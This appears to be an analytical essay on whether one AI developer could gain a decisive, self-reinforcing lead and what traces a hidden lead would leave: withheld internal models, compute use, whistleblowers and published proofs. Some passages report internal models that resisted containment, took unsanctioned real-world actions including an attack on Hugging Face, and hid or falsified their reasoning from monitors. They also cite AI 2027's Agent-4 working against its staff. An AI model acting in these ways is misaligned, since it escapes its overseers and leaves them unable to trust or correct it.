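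Suppose the leader is 12 ideas ahead of a rival that gains one idea a month. The leader's clock-time lead is 12 months, the time the rival needs to reach the leader's present position. If shared progress then makes everyone ten times faster, the rival gains ten ideas a month and needs only about five weeks to cover those 12 ideas. To keep a 12-month lead, the leader would have to be 120 ideas ahead.

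The result is different if every team hoards all its ideas. Suppose each team's stock of ideas doubles every year because it uses its own ideas to find more. The leader has 200 and the rival has 100, so the rival is one year behind. A year later they have 400 and 200. The gap has grown from 100 ideas to 200, but the rival is still one year behind. Kokotajlo compares the teams to two identical cars that accelerate up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car still reaches the motorway three seconds after the first.

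Real teams get much of their progress from outside. If 90 per cent of the new ideas the leader uses are public, those ideas speed up the follower too. The leader may still gain a little more of an edge in capability, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

Kokotajlo still believes that the lead needed for dominance shrinks as progress speeds up, because a month of faster progress contains more improvement. But the same example shows that the original argument still fails. At one idea a month, a decisive lead of 30 years amounts to 360 ideas. When everyone is ten times faster, the decisive lead falls to three years, which is still 360 ideas. The leader is 12 ideas ahead both before and after the acceleration, so acceleration alone brings it no closer to dominance. When a commenter suggested that dominance depends on the lead in ideas, Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and called his model janky.

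Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a fast transition would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century. A leading team might still keep its lead, because it attracts talent and investment, gets data from its users, and can lobby for rules that slow its competitors. It might also do an unusually large share of the research. Kokotajlo guessed that a company with 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage, though he did not derive that figure. A commenter added that secrets become easier to accumulate if research speeds up and spying does not. Kokotajlo agreed, but was unsure whether this would be enough.

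Christiano accepted that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but he had doubts about smaller organisations such as companies. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not need to fight its government if it could take control through lobbying and activism backed by better technology.

### How much of the progress is private

After the correction, the argument depends largely on how much of a leader's progress is its own. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and split the differences between models into four parts:

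- scale, meaning the computing power used for training
- shared progress, meaning gains over time that reached the whole field
- company technique, meaning a developer's consistent advantage at a given amount of computing power (the "secret sauce")
- whatever was particular to one model.

Scale explained 32 per cent of the differences among all models, and 45 per cent among those from major developers. Companies' techniques explained 14 to 18 per cent. Much of the rest was specific to individual models.

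Scale mattered far more at the frontier. The best model at the start of the period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30 per cent after an adjustment for guessing. The best at the end was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85 per cent and used about 5,000 times as much computing power. Mertens and colleagues measure improvement in log-odds, which give more weight to gains near 0 or 100 per cent than to gains in the middle.

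| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Scale | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Company technique | +0.3 |
| Particular to the model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

The parts do not sum exactly because of rounding. Scale alone more than accounts for the improvement, and shared progress contributed about twice as much as company technique. In terms of ideas, this looks like Kokotajlo's wind. A leader whose only advantage was better methods would have had a small lead that shrank as the field improved.

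Companies' own techniques made a much bigger difference to small models than to large ones. By these estimates, Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its computing power as small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Even within one company, the most efficient tenth of models got at least 41 times as much out of computing power as the least efficient tenth. Secret methods have therefore done more to improve small models than to improve the best ones.

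These results probably understate private progress somewhat. The method gives each company one fixed level of technique, so it attributes a secret discovery made halfway through the period to individual models rather than to the company. The sample also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When Mertens and colleagues added the ten they had excluded, the frontier depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. They had to rely on outside estimates of computing power for the biggest proprietary models, but scale still dominated when they removed those models.

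Anyone can use a published idea, but a data centre's computing power helps mainly its owner and the customers who rent it. If progress at the frontier depends mostly on scale, a leader can share nearly all its methods and stay ahead for as long as it can outspend its rivals on chips.

### Whether cheaper models catch up

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to a developer that cannot keep up with such spending. The paper's low-budget developer spends the same amount on computing power every year but still improves, because chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. The frontier developer gets the same benefits and also increases its spending exponentially.

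Whether the low-budget developer catches up depends on how performance is measured. If performance has a maximum, the gap eventually closes because the leader runs out of room to improve. Chess engines, for example, keep getting stronger, but any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so the best engine has no advantage left for that purpose. If performance has no maximum, the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. This double logarithm itself grows extremely slowly, since squaring computing power adds only a small fixed amount to it.

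The same two models can therefore seem to converge on one measure and diverge on another. Suppose the leader's accuracy on a task rises from 99 to 99.99 per cent while the follower's rises from 90 to 99 per cent. The gap in accuracy has shrunk from nine percentage points to about one, but the follower used to make 10 times as many errors as the leader and now makes 100 times as many. Someone who checks the work after every short step will hardly notice the difference, but it will matter a great deal to someone who wants an AI agent to work alone for a month, because the length of task a model can finish is roughly in inverse proportion to its error rate per step.

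Measuring the lead in clock time gives a third answer. Suppose shared progress makes each dollar of computing four times as effective every year, and the leader also quadruples its spending every year while the follower's spending stays flat. After two years, the leader has 256 times the effective computing power it started with, a level the follower needs four years to reach. After four years, the leader is at a level the follower needs eight years to reach. The lead has grown from two years to four, even if both models score close to 100 per cent on every test in use.

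Fogelson and colleagues add that the gap between leader and follower usually widens before it closes, and that convergence may take a long time. If the leader keeps its methods private, the follower is slowed further, but it keeps catching up on bounded measures as long as some progress is shared. If the feared ability has a threshold, such as guiding a novice through the key steps in making a biological weapon, restricting a rival's access to chips only delays when the rival reaches it. The leader's models then show early what many cheaper models will be able to do later. In a direct contest, being slightly better may be enough to win every time, so a lead can matter even when the measured gap is tiny. Fogelson and colleagues say their framework does not cover winner-takes-all rewards of this kind.

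### When a lead pays for itself

In these calculations, the leader's spending grows at a fixed rate, whatever it earns from being ahead. Sytsma, an economist at RAND, drops this assumption in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026). He models two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, and asks when an early lead in AGI becomes self-reinforcing, a condition he calls a decisive economic advantage. The term concerns income, and such an advantage does not by itself give the leader military control over anyone.

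The model tracks the gaps between the two blocs in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it, and the hardware available to run it. Some versions also include a gap in other capital, such as buildings and machines. Together, these gaps determine the income gap. On its own, each gap tends to shrink as the follower imitates and invests, but the gaps can also widen one another. Better AI leads to wider deployment, which produces experience and data that improve the AI. Higher income pays for more hardware, which allows still wider deployment.

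Consider the loop between quality and deployment when hardware is plentiful. If neither gap reinforces itself, they widen when

*(effect of deployment on quality) × (effect of quality on deployment) > (fading rate of the quality gap) × (fading rate of the deployment gap)*

Suppose both gaps stand at 1 and each would fade by 0.2 a year if left alone. If each gap also adds 0.1 a year to the other, both gaps shrink and the blocs converge. If each adds 0.3, both gaps grow by 0.1 in the first year and continue to grow. This matches the formula, since 0.3 × 0.3 (0.09) is more than 0.2 × 0.2 (0.04). These rates determine whether a lead grows or fades, regardless of its initial size.

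A hardware shortage limits how far the leader can deploy its AI, but it does not necessarily help the follower. The leader has more income to spend on building hardware, and if it spends enough, the shortage protects its lead, because the poorer bloc cannot afford to do the same.

Divergence can also have a simpler cause. If better AI directly speeds up AI research, the team with better AI improves it faster, so the gaps widen regardless of the other feedback loops. This is the model's version of an intelligence explosion.

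Nobody knows how strong these effects are, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader started 3, 6, 12 or 24 months ahead. The table shows the outcomes after 20 years when investment responds quickly to higher productivity.

| Head start | Blocs converge | Gaps widen, income gap below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 34% | 46% |
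| 6 months | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 12 months | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 16% | 62% |

When investment responded slowly, a smaller share reached a hundredfold gap, rising from 39 per cent with a 3-month head start to 58 per cent with 24 months. A longer head start made the divergence more extreme but hardly changed how often the blocs diverged, as expected from the threshold.

A hundredfold gap emerged in 2,024 runs. In 1,942 of them, or 96 per cent, better AI directly sped up AI research. Reinvestment in hardware drove the gap in another 80, and the loop between quality and deployment drove it in the remaining two. The runs with an intelligence explosion took about ten years on average to reach it, and the others usually took longer.

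These shares partly reflect the inputs Sytsma chose, so they aren't probabilities. Sytsma drew the strength of the research feedback evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and every positive value means an intelligence explosion, so about 62 per cent of the runs had one by assumption. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without one, only 82 (between 5 and 6 per cent) reached a hundredfold gap. "Decisive" can also describe a fairly small advantage. In the runs where the gaps widened but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer than the follower after 20 years.

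Sytsma then reran the simulations that had reached a hundredfold gap, but let the follower intervene once the leader's income was five times the follower's. One policy, "full-stack denial," restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows both its research and its hardware growth. Another, "ecosystem containment," tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy kept the gap below a hundredfold for the rest of the 20 years.

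| Policy and strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment, weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Ecosystem containment, medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 0.8% | 19% |

In runs with an intelligence explosion, strong denial worked about 25 per cent of the time if the follower began it early, and its success rate fell quickly as the gap grew. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than force. That conclusion fits these runs better than those without an intelligence explosion, where strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases even though it started when the leader was already five times richer. The figures without an intelligence explosion come from only about 80 runs.

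The model makes several large assumptions. One is that AGI can replace human workers in every task and works reliably, with no accidents, misuse or loss of control. The model also assumes that the blocs produce a single kind of good and that there are no alliances, third parties or sudden breakthroughs. Finally, it holds the strength of each effect constant, so catching up never gets easier as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if it did get easier, fewer leads would grow, and some that grow without limit in the model would level off at a very large gap. An appendix relaxes the assumption that AGI can replace workers in every task and finds that a decisive advantage could still occur, though its timing would probably change.

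Sytsma's practical advice depends less on the exact numbers. He wants governments to watch for the point when the gap between competitors stops shrinking and starts growing, as well as for the next record in AI capability. He suggests tracking how fast deployment grows, how much AI income goes into more hardware, and how much models improve through use. A leader that is two years ahead but gains little from its position may be less worrying than one that is three months ahead and reinvests everything. Outsiders can track hardware investment fairly easily, but they have a much harder time learning how much a model improves through use or speeds up its developer's research. That research feedback accounted for nearly all of the hundredfold gaps.

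### Where AI-driven research would concentrate power

How that feedback affects a lead depends on which parts of AI development it involves. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three cases. In the first, AI systems improve only software, which includes algorithms, training data and ways of using a finished model. In the second, they also design better chips. In the third, robots also build the chips and the factories. All three authors work at Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI.

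| Type of explosion | Main delay in each cycle | Chance that progress keeps accelerating | Who would control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms |
| Software and chip design | Many months to bring new designs into factories and produce enough chips | About 75% | The same owners, with influence for chip suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
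| Software, chip design and chip production | Years to build factories | About 90% | Much of the industrial economy, possibly including China and the Gulf states |

The chances are rough judgments that assume AI has already automated the work involved and that regulation or conflict does not interfere. Software progress accelerates only if doubling research effort more than doubles software efficiency. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The chance for software is close to even because this estimate is close to the threshold of 1.

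A software explosion is the most likely to come first and the most likely to concentrate power. Because it needs no new factories, the leader does not depend on chip suppliers for each further step, and power could end up with one country or even one company. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds that progress could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of hardware, partly because better algorithms make experiments and training runs faster.

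Kokotajlo's car analogy helps explain why this case is so different from ordinary progress. When a company's own AI systems do most of its research on its own chips, most of its new ideas are private. Progress then depends less on ideas that all teams share, and the leader stays the same number of months ahead while each month brings more progress. If the leader also has more chips than its rival, it can run more AI researchers, and its lead can grow in months too. Kokotajlo's 2019 argument therefore becomes plausible again if the source of the acceleration is itself private, a condition he had not stated.

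The lead may not last even then. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, a software explosion slows after a gain equal to about a thousandfold increase in computing power, and further progress has to wait for chips. A rival three months behind with a similar stock of chips would reach the same point about three months later, so the leader would have only that long to make its advantage durable. Davidson and colleagues warn that the leaders of such a project might use AI to stage a coup. The "secret sauce" results, in which scale accounts for most of the frontier's recent progress, also give some reason to doubt that software alone could advance it very far. However, people did nearly all the research in the period covered, so the results don't measure how much AI researchers could achieve with the same chips.

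### The fast follower

Parker Whitfill, who studies the economics of AI, questions whether a leader could keep its AI researchers to itself. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A competitor could then use GPT-8 to train its own GPT-9, overtaking OpenAI without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. Whitfill asks how the leader could stop this, legally or technically, if it sells access to the model.

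One answer is that the leader would not sell access to its best model. It could use that model internally and release only a weaker general model, strong models for narrow tasks, or the products its AI systems make. It could also limit how much outsiders use the model. Such limits would matter if automated research takes a lot of computing power, because a competitor would then need an enormous number of queries to do much research. OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of its models, already does something similar on a small scale by hiding its models' full reasoning so that competitors cannot learn from it. None of these measures would help if someone stole the model's weights.

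Release dates then directly affect the lead. If the leader uses a model internally for six months before selling access, a fast follower starts six months late, and the leader may have a better model by then. At today's pace, the leader might advance by one generation of models during that delay. If research were ten times faster, six months would bring as much progress as five years do now, and the released model might do little to help the follower catch up.

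But in Sytsma's model, a lead grows partly through deployment, which brings in experience and the income that pays for hardware. A company that keeps its best system to itself gives up some of both, while a company that sells it supplies its rivals with a better researcher. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that investors or a parent company would cover the losses. He mentioned that DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year, but the chips for a frontier project now cost far more than that. A leader might therefore have to keep selling at least its second-best model, unless a government pays for the work or the company can earn enough from what its AI makes without letting anyone else use it.

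## What outsiders would see if one team were far ahead

A company that keeps its best model for its own research gives its rivals less to copy. It also leaves outsiders comparing released models, when the real race is between the models inside the companies. The two comparisons are related:

*real lead = lead among released models + leader's internal gap − rival's internal gap*

A company's internal gap is how many months its best internal model is ahead of its best released one. Suppose two companies' released models are equally good. If one company's internal gap is nine months and the other's is two, the first company is seven months ahead. If both gaps are nine months, neither company leads, but both have internal models nine months ahead of what the public has. So outsiders who learn only that a company has a much stronger model in-house can't tell whether it is far ahead of other companies.

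### Why a leader might stop releasing its best models

Companies most often cite safety as their reason for holding back a model. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold in the company's own rules on dangerous capabilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The delay lasted only weeks. By early September OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the threshold for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), it still planned a broad release, but at first only trusted testers would get the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities. If the safeguards for a later model took a year, a large gap could open between the developer's internal and public models without the developer meaning to hide anything.

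A leader may also withhold a model so that rivals cannot learn from it. Once a model is good enough at AI research, the company may gain more from using it there than from selling access, since chips serving customers cannot run experiments at the same time. Outsiders will struggle to tell these motives apart. In *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, the fictional company OpenBrain cites danger when it withholds a model, but it also wants to concentrate on its own research.

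Some internal models were never meant for release. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which it had found noticeably better than its top model, Mythos 5, at many internal tasks. Staff used both heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), instead attributed the decision to increased concern about risk. If Anthropic's explanation is true, anyone who counted withheld models as evidence of danger would have been wrong to include Model 2.

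Whatever the motive, outsiders lose the signs they rely on most. Without a release, independent testers have nothing to test, and the only benchmark scores are those the company chooses to publish. The company's own tests may not help much either. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Outsiders also lose the evidence that comes from misuse, because the criminals and curious users who find out a great deal about what a public model can do cannot try one that only employees can use.

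An accident could still reveal abilities that the leading team has not announced. Fortune (2026) reported that models Anthropic and OpenAI were testing internally took unsanctioned actions in the real world in 2026, including an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such incidents depend on a failure of containment, and a more careful leader would have fewer of them.

### What the public sees in *AI 2027*

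*AI 2027* shows how little of a lead outsiders might see. In its scenario, OpenBrain's competitors are 3 to 9 months behind. OpenBrain releases strong models whenever its competitors seem to catch up, but stops doing so at the end of 2026.

| Date in the scenario | Inside OpenBrain | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Agent-1 speeds up research | OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, a cheaper version |
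| January 2027 | Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress | No release |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than the best humans; the pace is 4 times normal | No release |
| July 2027 | AI systems do most of the research; the pace has passed 10 times normal | Rivals release models close to January's Agent-2. OpenBrain announces AGI and releases Agent-3-mini |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 raises the pace to about 50 times normal; staff find signs that it is working against them | Agent-3-mini is still OpenBrain's newest public model |
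| October 2027 | Staff argue over whether to stop using Agent-4 | A whistleblower's leak reaches the *New York Times*, and the public hears of Agent-4 for the first time |

For the first half of 2027, anyone ranking companies by their releases would see OpenBrain make no progress while its rivals improved. In July, just before Agent-3-mini came out, they might conclude that OpenBrain had fallen behind.

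The delays are short, but the company makes more than a year of ordinary progress during each one. The public waits about four months for a weaker version of Agent-3. At 4 to 10 times the normal pace, the company makes 16 to 40 months of ordinary algorithmic progress in that time. News of Agent-4 gets out after about a month, but by then the company is making a year's progress every week, so the delay covers about four years of progress.

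Some outsiders know much more than others. In January, a few dozen American officials know what Agent-2 can do, and so do Chinese spies, who help steal its weights in February. Britain's AI Security Institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain has defined deployment as external release, so in May the British government knows nothing about the new models. The leading Chinese company remains only about two months behind, though at OpenBrain's pace two months brings as much algorithmic progress as several years normally would.

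The scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues is one imagined course of events. When they published it, they thought AGI was more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year, though their median forecasts were somewhat later. They warn that everything after 2026 is much less grounded than what comes before. The scenario is most useful here for thinking through what traces a hidden leader might leave.

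### Computing power that products do not explain

Analysts can look for hidden work by estimating a company's total computing power from its data centres and chip purchases, then subtracting what its products need. The remainder goes to training, experiments and internal use. If the remainder grew quickly while the company released nothing new, that would suggest the company had found a more valuable use for its chips than serving customers.

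The analyst is subtracting one rough estimate from another, so the result is very uncertain. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power, give or take 10, and its products use 50, give or take 15. The remainder could be anything from 25 to 75. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain needs only 6 per cent of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3, which write nearly all its research code. Its experiments take another 25 per cent. The analyst would miss the 6 per cent entirely, and the 25 per cent would not by itself show that OpenBrain was ahead, because companies that are not ahead also use a lot of computing power for experiments.

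A large remainder may also just mean that the company is training its next public model, renting out capacity or waiting for customers. The method is better at ruling out a huge secret effort, because a company whose products visibly strain its capacity probably isn't running one on the same chips. It works worst for a breakthrough that needs little computing power.

### Researchers who stop publishing

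In early 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign physics journals in a Voronezh library for responses to his work. Two years earlier, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split with no outside trigger. He found no response. Papers on nuclear fission had almost disappeared from the journals, and so had the names of the field's leading researchers. Flyorov inferred that a secret nuclear programme existed, and that April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

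Flyorov was right that there was a bomb programme, but the lack of published fission papers was poor evidence of how far it had got. American physicists had begun voluntarily withholding such papers in 1940, well before the United States had a large bomb project, and the first reactor did not run until December 1942. Soviet intelligence had also reported on British bomb research in 1941, so his letter was not Moscow's only warning.

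The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Fission physicists normally published, so their silence was strange. Leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so more silence from them would barely stand out. Fission was also a small enough field for one reader to notice who had stopped publishing, while AI produces too many papers for that. Most importantly, Flyorov wanted to know whether a programme existed, and the silence of 1942 was better evidence of that than of how far the programme had got. Everyone already knows that several companies are trying to build advanced AI, and the question now is how far each has got.

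AI companies can also publicize their results while keeping their methods secret. When OpenAI published its proof on the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026, it disclosed how many AI agents had worked on the proof and how many messages they had sent, but not what had made the new model better. Someone watching for missing papers, as Flyorov did, would have seen a very prominent paper instead.

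A more useful version of his method would follow particular people and topics. If ten researchers at four companies regularly published on one method, and the three from a single company stopped within a few months while the others continued, that would be stronger evidence than a general decline in openness, but still weak. Researchers change projects, found companies and get tired of social media, and a company about to go public has legal reasons to restrict what its staff say. As of September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, Axios reported.

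### Selective access

A leader that withholds a model from the public may still show it to a government, a partner or a few testers. More people then know about the model, and they might talk about it or visibly change what they do. In *AI 2027*, AI rises from fifth to second among the American administration's priorities within weeks of the first briefing on Agent-2, and the government puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team after the theft. Outsiders might notice new contracts, a sudden rise in demand for security clearances, or officials who suddenly take the subject more seriously.

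Restricted access has been better evidence that a model has a dangerous ability than that its developer is ahead. OpenAI limited Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, and Anthropic had earlier restricted Claude Mythos Preview for similar reasons. The two competitors imposed these restrictions within months of each other, as one would expect if both were approaching the same threshold.

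Access can also mislead the people who receive it. In *AI 2027*, allies get limited use of isolated copies of Agent-3 in August, and are outraged in October when they realise that OpenBrain had moved on to a newer model. Unless the law requires reports on internal use, an ally that relies on voluntary access has to ask whether it is seeing the best model that exists or only the best one the company is willing to show.

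### Staff who speak out

Employees can see things that outsiders can't, and many have spoken publicly. In February 2026, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that a round of warnings had hardly registered in the White House or Congress. In August, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed.

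*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, gave the fullest account, drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They described unreleased models far more powerful than any the companies had released, and said many employees no longer believed such models could be released safely. In internal tests, some models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some of the most advanced hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or wrote down a false version of it. Employees and other researchers were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently, and some thought the companies should stop training new models. The sources did not claim that any model yet surpassed people in virtually every field.

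OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson agreed with part of the criticism, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. Neither company disputed that the stronger models existed.

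This is good evidence of large internal gaps at two companies. The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, but that would distort what they said about the danger more than their basic claim that better models existed. It is much weaker evidence about who leads, because an employee sees the internal models of one company and only the public models of its rivals. If every company's internal models are nine months ahead of its public ones, staff at each could believe that they are nine months ahead of everyone else. A journalist with sources at several companies is better placed to compare, and Mills found the same worry at both companies.

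The reasons employees give can also be informative. Marks, another researcher who spoke out in September, said that companies continue partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors, according to Fortune. Employees of a company that was privately years ahead would have less reason to say this, although its managers might still use the race as an excuse. Employers can also keep staff from speaking out. OpenBrain fires or sidelines some people sympathetic to AI safety because it fears they might become whistleblowers, and the public hears nothing from its remaining staff for months afterwards.

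### Results too strong for any public model

A company can also reveal a hidden model by publishing something that no released model could have produced. Mathematical proofs are well suited to this because outsiders can check them without access to the system that found them. By 2026 such results were appearing regularly.

| Date in 2026 | Result | Unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| May | Disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture about distances between points in a plane | OpenAI model |
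| August | Ten results on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade | Internal version of OpenAI's Astra |
| September | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI model more capable than Astra |
| November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Research version of Anthropic's Claude |
| December | Disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | OpenAI model |

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, gave outsiders about five weeks' notice of what the next public model could do. OpenAI released that model, Astra, in the second week of September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). By then, Astra was already out of date inside the company.

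That same week OpenAI announced that an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. It proved that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time, even if the fluid starts at rest and the force on it is smooth. According to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, set agents to work on the problem on 1 September, and had the proof about 88 hours later. Outsiders therefore learned of the model 11 days after its training began, far sooner than they could expect to from a leak or a regular report. By contrast, the information in Anthropic's August risk report was a month old when the report appeared, since it covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic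 ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Mills reports that an unreleased OpenAI model has since helped prove results on hundreds of problems. On 4 December, OpenAI released six more papers, on four-dimensional spheres. An internal model had constructed a space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that one such space is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and that the proof-checking language Lean accepted the proof that one exists.

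These proofs show that the companies have systems that can do this work, but it is harder to tell how much better the underlying model is than a public one. About 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that solved Navier–Stokes, and the whole effort on that problem generated about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that models write in). OpenAI did not report what Astra would have achieved with the same resources. Some of the apparent gap between models may therefore come from spending, and a rich customer could close that part. The August results are better evidence about the model itself, because OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000.

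Companies also choose what to announce. Willison (2026), commenting on the August results, pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems the model had failed to solve. Ten successes in 12 attempts would suggest a very different model from ten in 1,000. Excellence in mathematics also does not prove an equal lead in fields where answers are harder to check.

The most serious weakness is that a leading team that wanted to hide its progress would not publish. OpenAI wrote that it released the Navier–Stokes proof partly to inform the world about the pace of AI progress. A government programme, or a company afraid of regulation, could solve the same problem and keep the proof secret.

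### Two companies with the same sign

An analyst quoted by Axios in August thought Anthropic would most likely reach AGI first if it continued its internal work while everyone else held back. Anthropic had just disclosed Model 2 and OpenAI had just delayed Astra, so this was reasonable given the evidence available. But OpenAI had delayed only the release and was continuing its research. Two weeks later, it began training the model that solved Navier–Stokes.

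When the second company shows the same sign, the most likely explanation shifts from one team being far ahead to the two being close. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the second company has a 60 per cent chance of matching a striking result within three months if the two are level, and a 10 per cent chance if the first is a year ahead. A match would then multiply the odds that they are level rather than a year apart by six. The events of 2026 fit this pattern. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came in September, and the Riemann proof, which an Anthropic mathematician presented using an unreleased Claude, followed in November. Axios noted in September that Google had also reported advances in AI-driven mathematics. At least two companies seem to have similar unreleased capabilities, though different theorems can't be measured on one scale, and comparing them could easily miss a lead of a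 few months.

OpenAI's account of its September effort shows how quickly rivals react. The company put thousands of agents to work within a day of hearing a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. The rumour was wrong, and OpenAI later traced it to work by an Anthropic employee and a New York University mathematician on a related problem about fluids without viscosity. A company whose real results leaked even slightly might not be able to hide its progress from rivals for long.

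A fairer comparison would give every company's best internal model the same new problems at the same time. A challenge called First Proof came close in February 2026, when eleven mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems with a one-week deadline. OpenAI reported in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it had entered an internal model. It first claimed six solutions and then withdrew one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*. If every leading company entered, and one solved nine problems while the rest solved two, that would be much better evidence of a single leader than separate announcements. But entry is voluntary, and a company that wanted to hide its lead could stay away or send an older model.

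## What would be visible when many teams compete

A company with no close rival can keep its best model in-house and lose few customers. When several companies have similar models, any company that holds its model back loses business to the others, so competition tends to lead companies to release their models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that a new frontier model came out every 213 days on average in the early years of large language models. The interval fell to 120 days after the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, and to 51 days once OpenAI and Anthropic were competing over AI agents.

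Companies may also release models sooner after training them. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as Cloutier and colleagues assume, it took 114 days to release Fable, the version for general use. Two models are too few to establish a trend, though. Competition leads companies to release more models, but not necessarily their best ones. The employees who spoke to Mills in November 2026 described much stronger unreleased models at both companies.

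### How reasoning models spread

Competing teams also copy each other, as happened with reasoning models. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. According to Epoch AI's *o1-preview*, the model solved 82 per cent of the hardest problems in a standard mathematics test, compared with 51 per cent for the model OpenAI had released four months earlier. Other developers soon released reasoning models of their own.

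| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview |
| November 2024 | The Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba all have reasoning models |
| December 2024 | Google releases Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight reasoning model |
| February 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can also reason at length |
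| May 2025 | An updated R1 closes the gap that o1-preview had opened |

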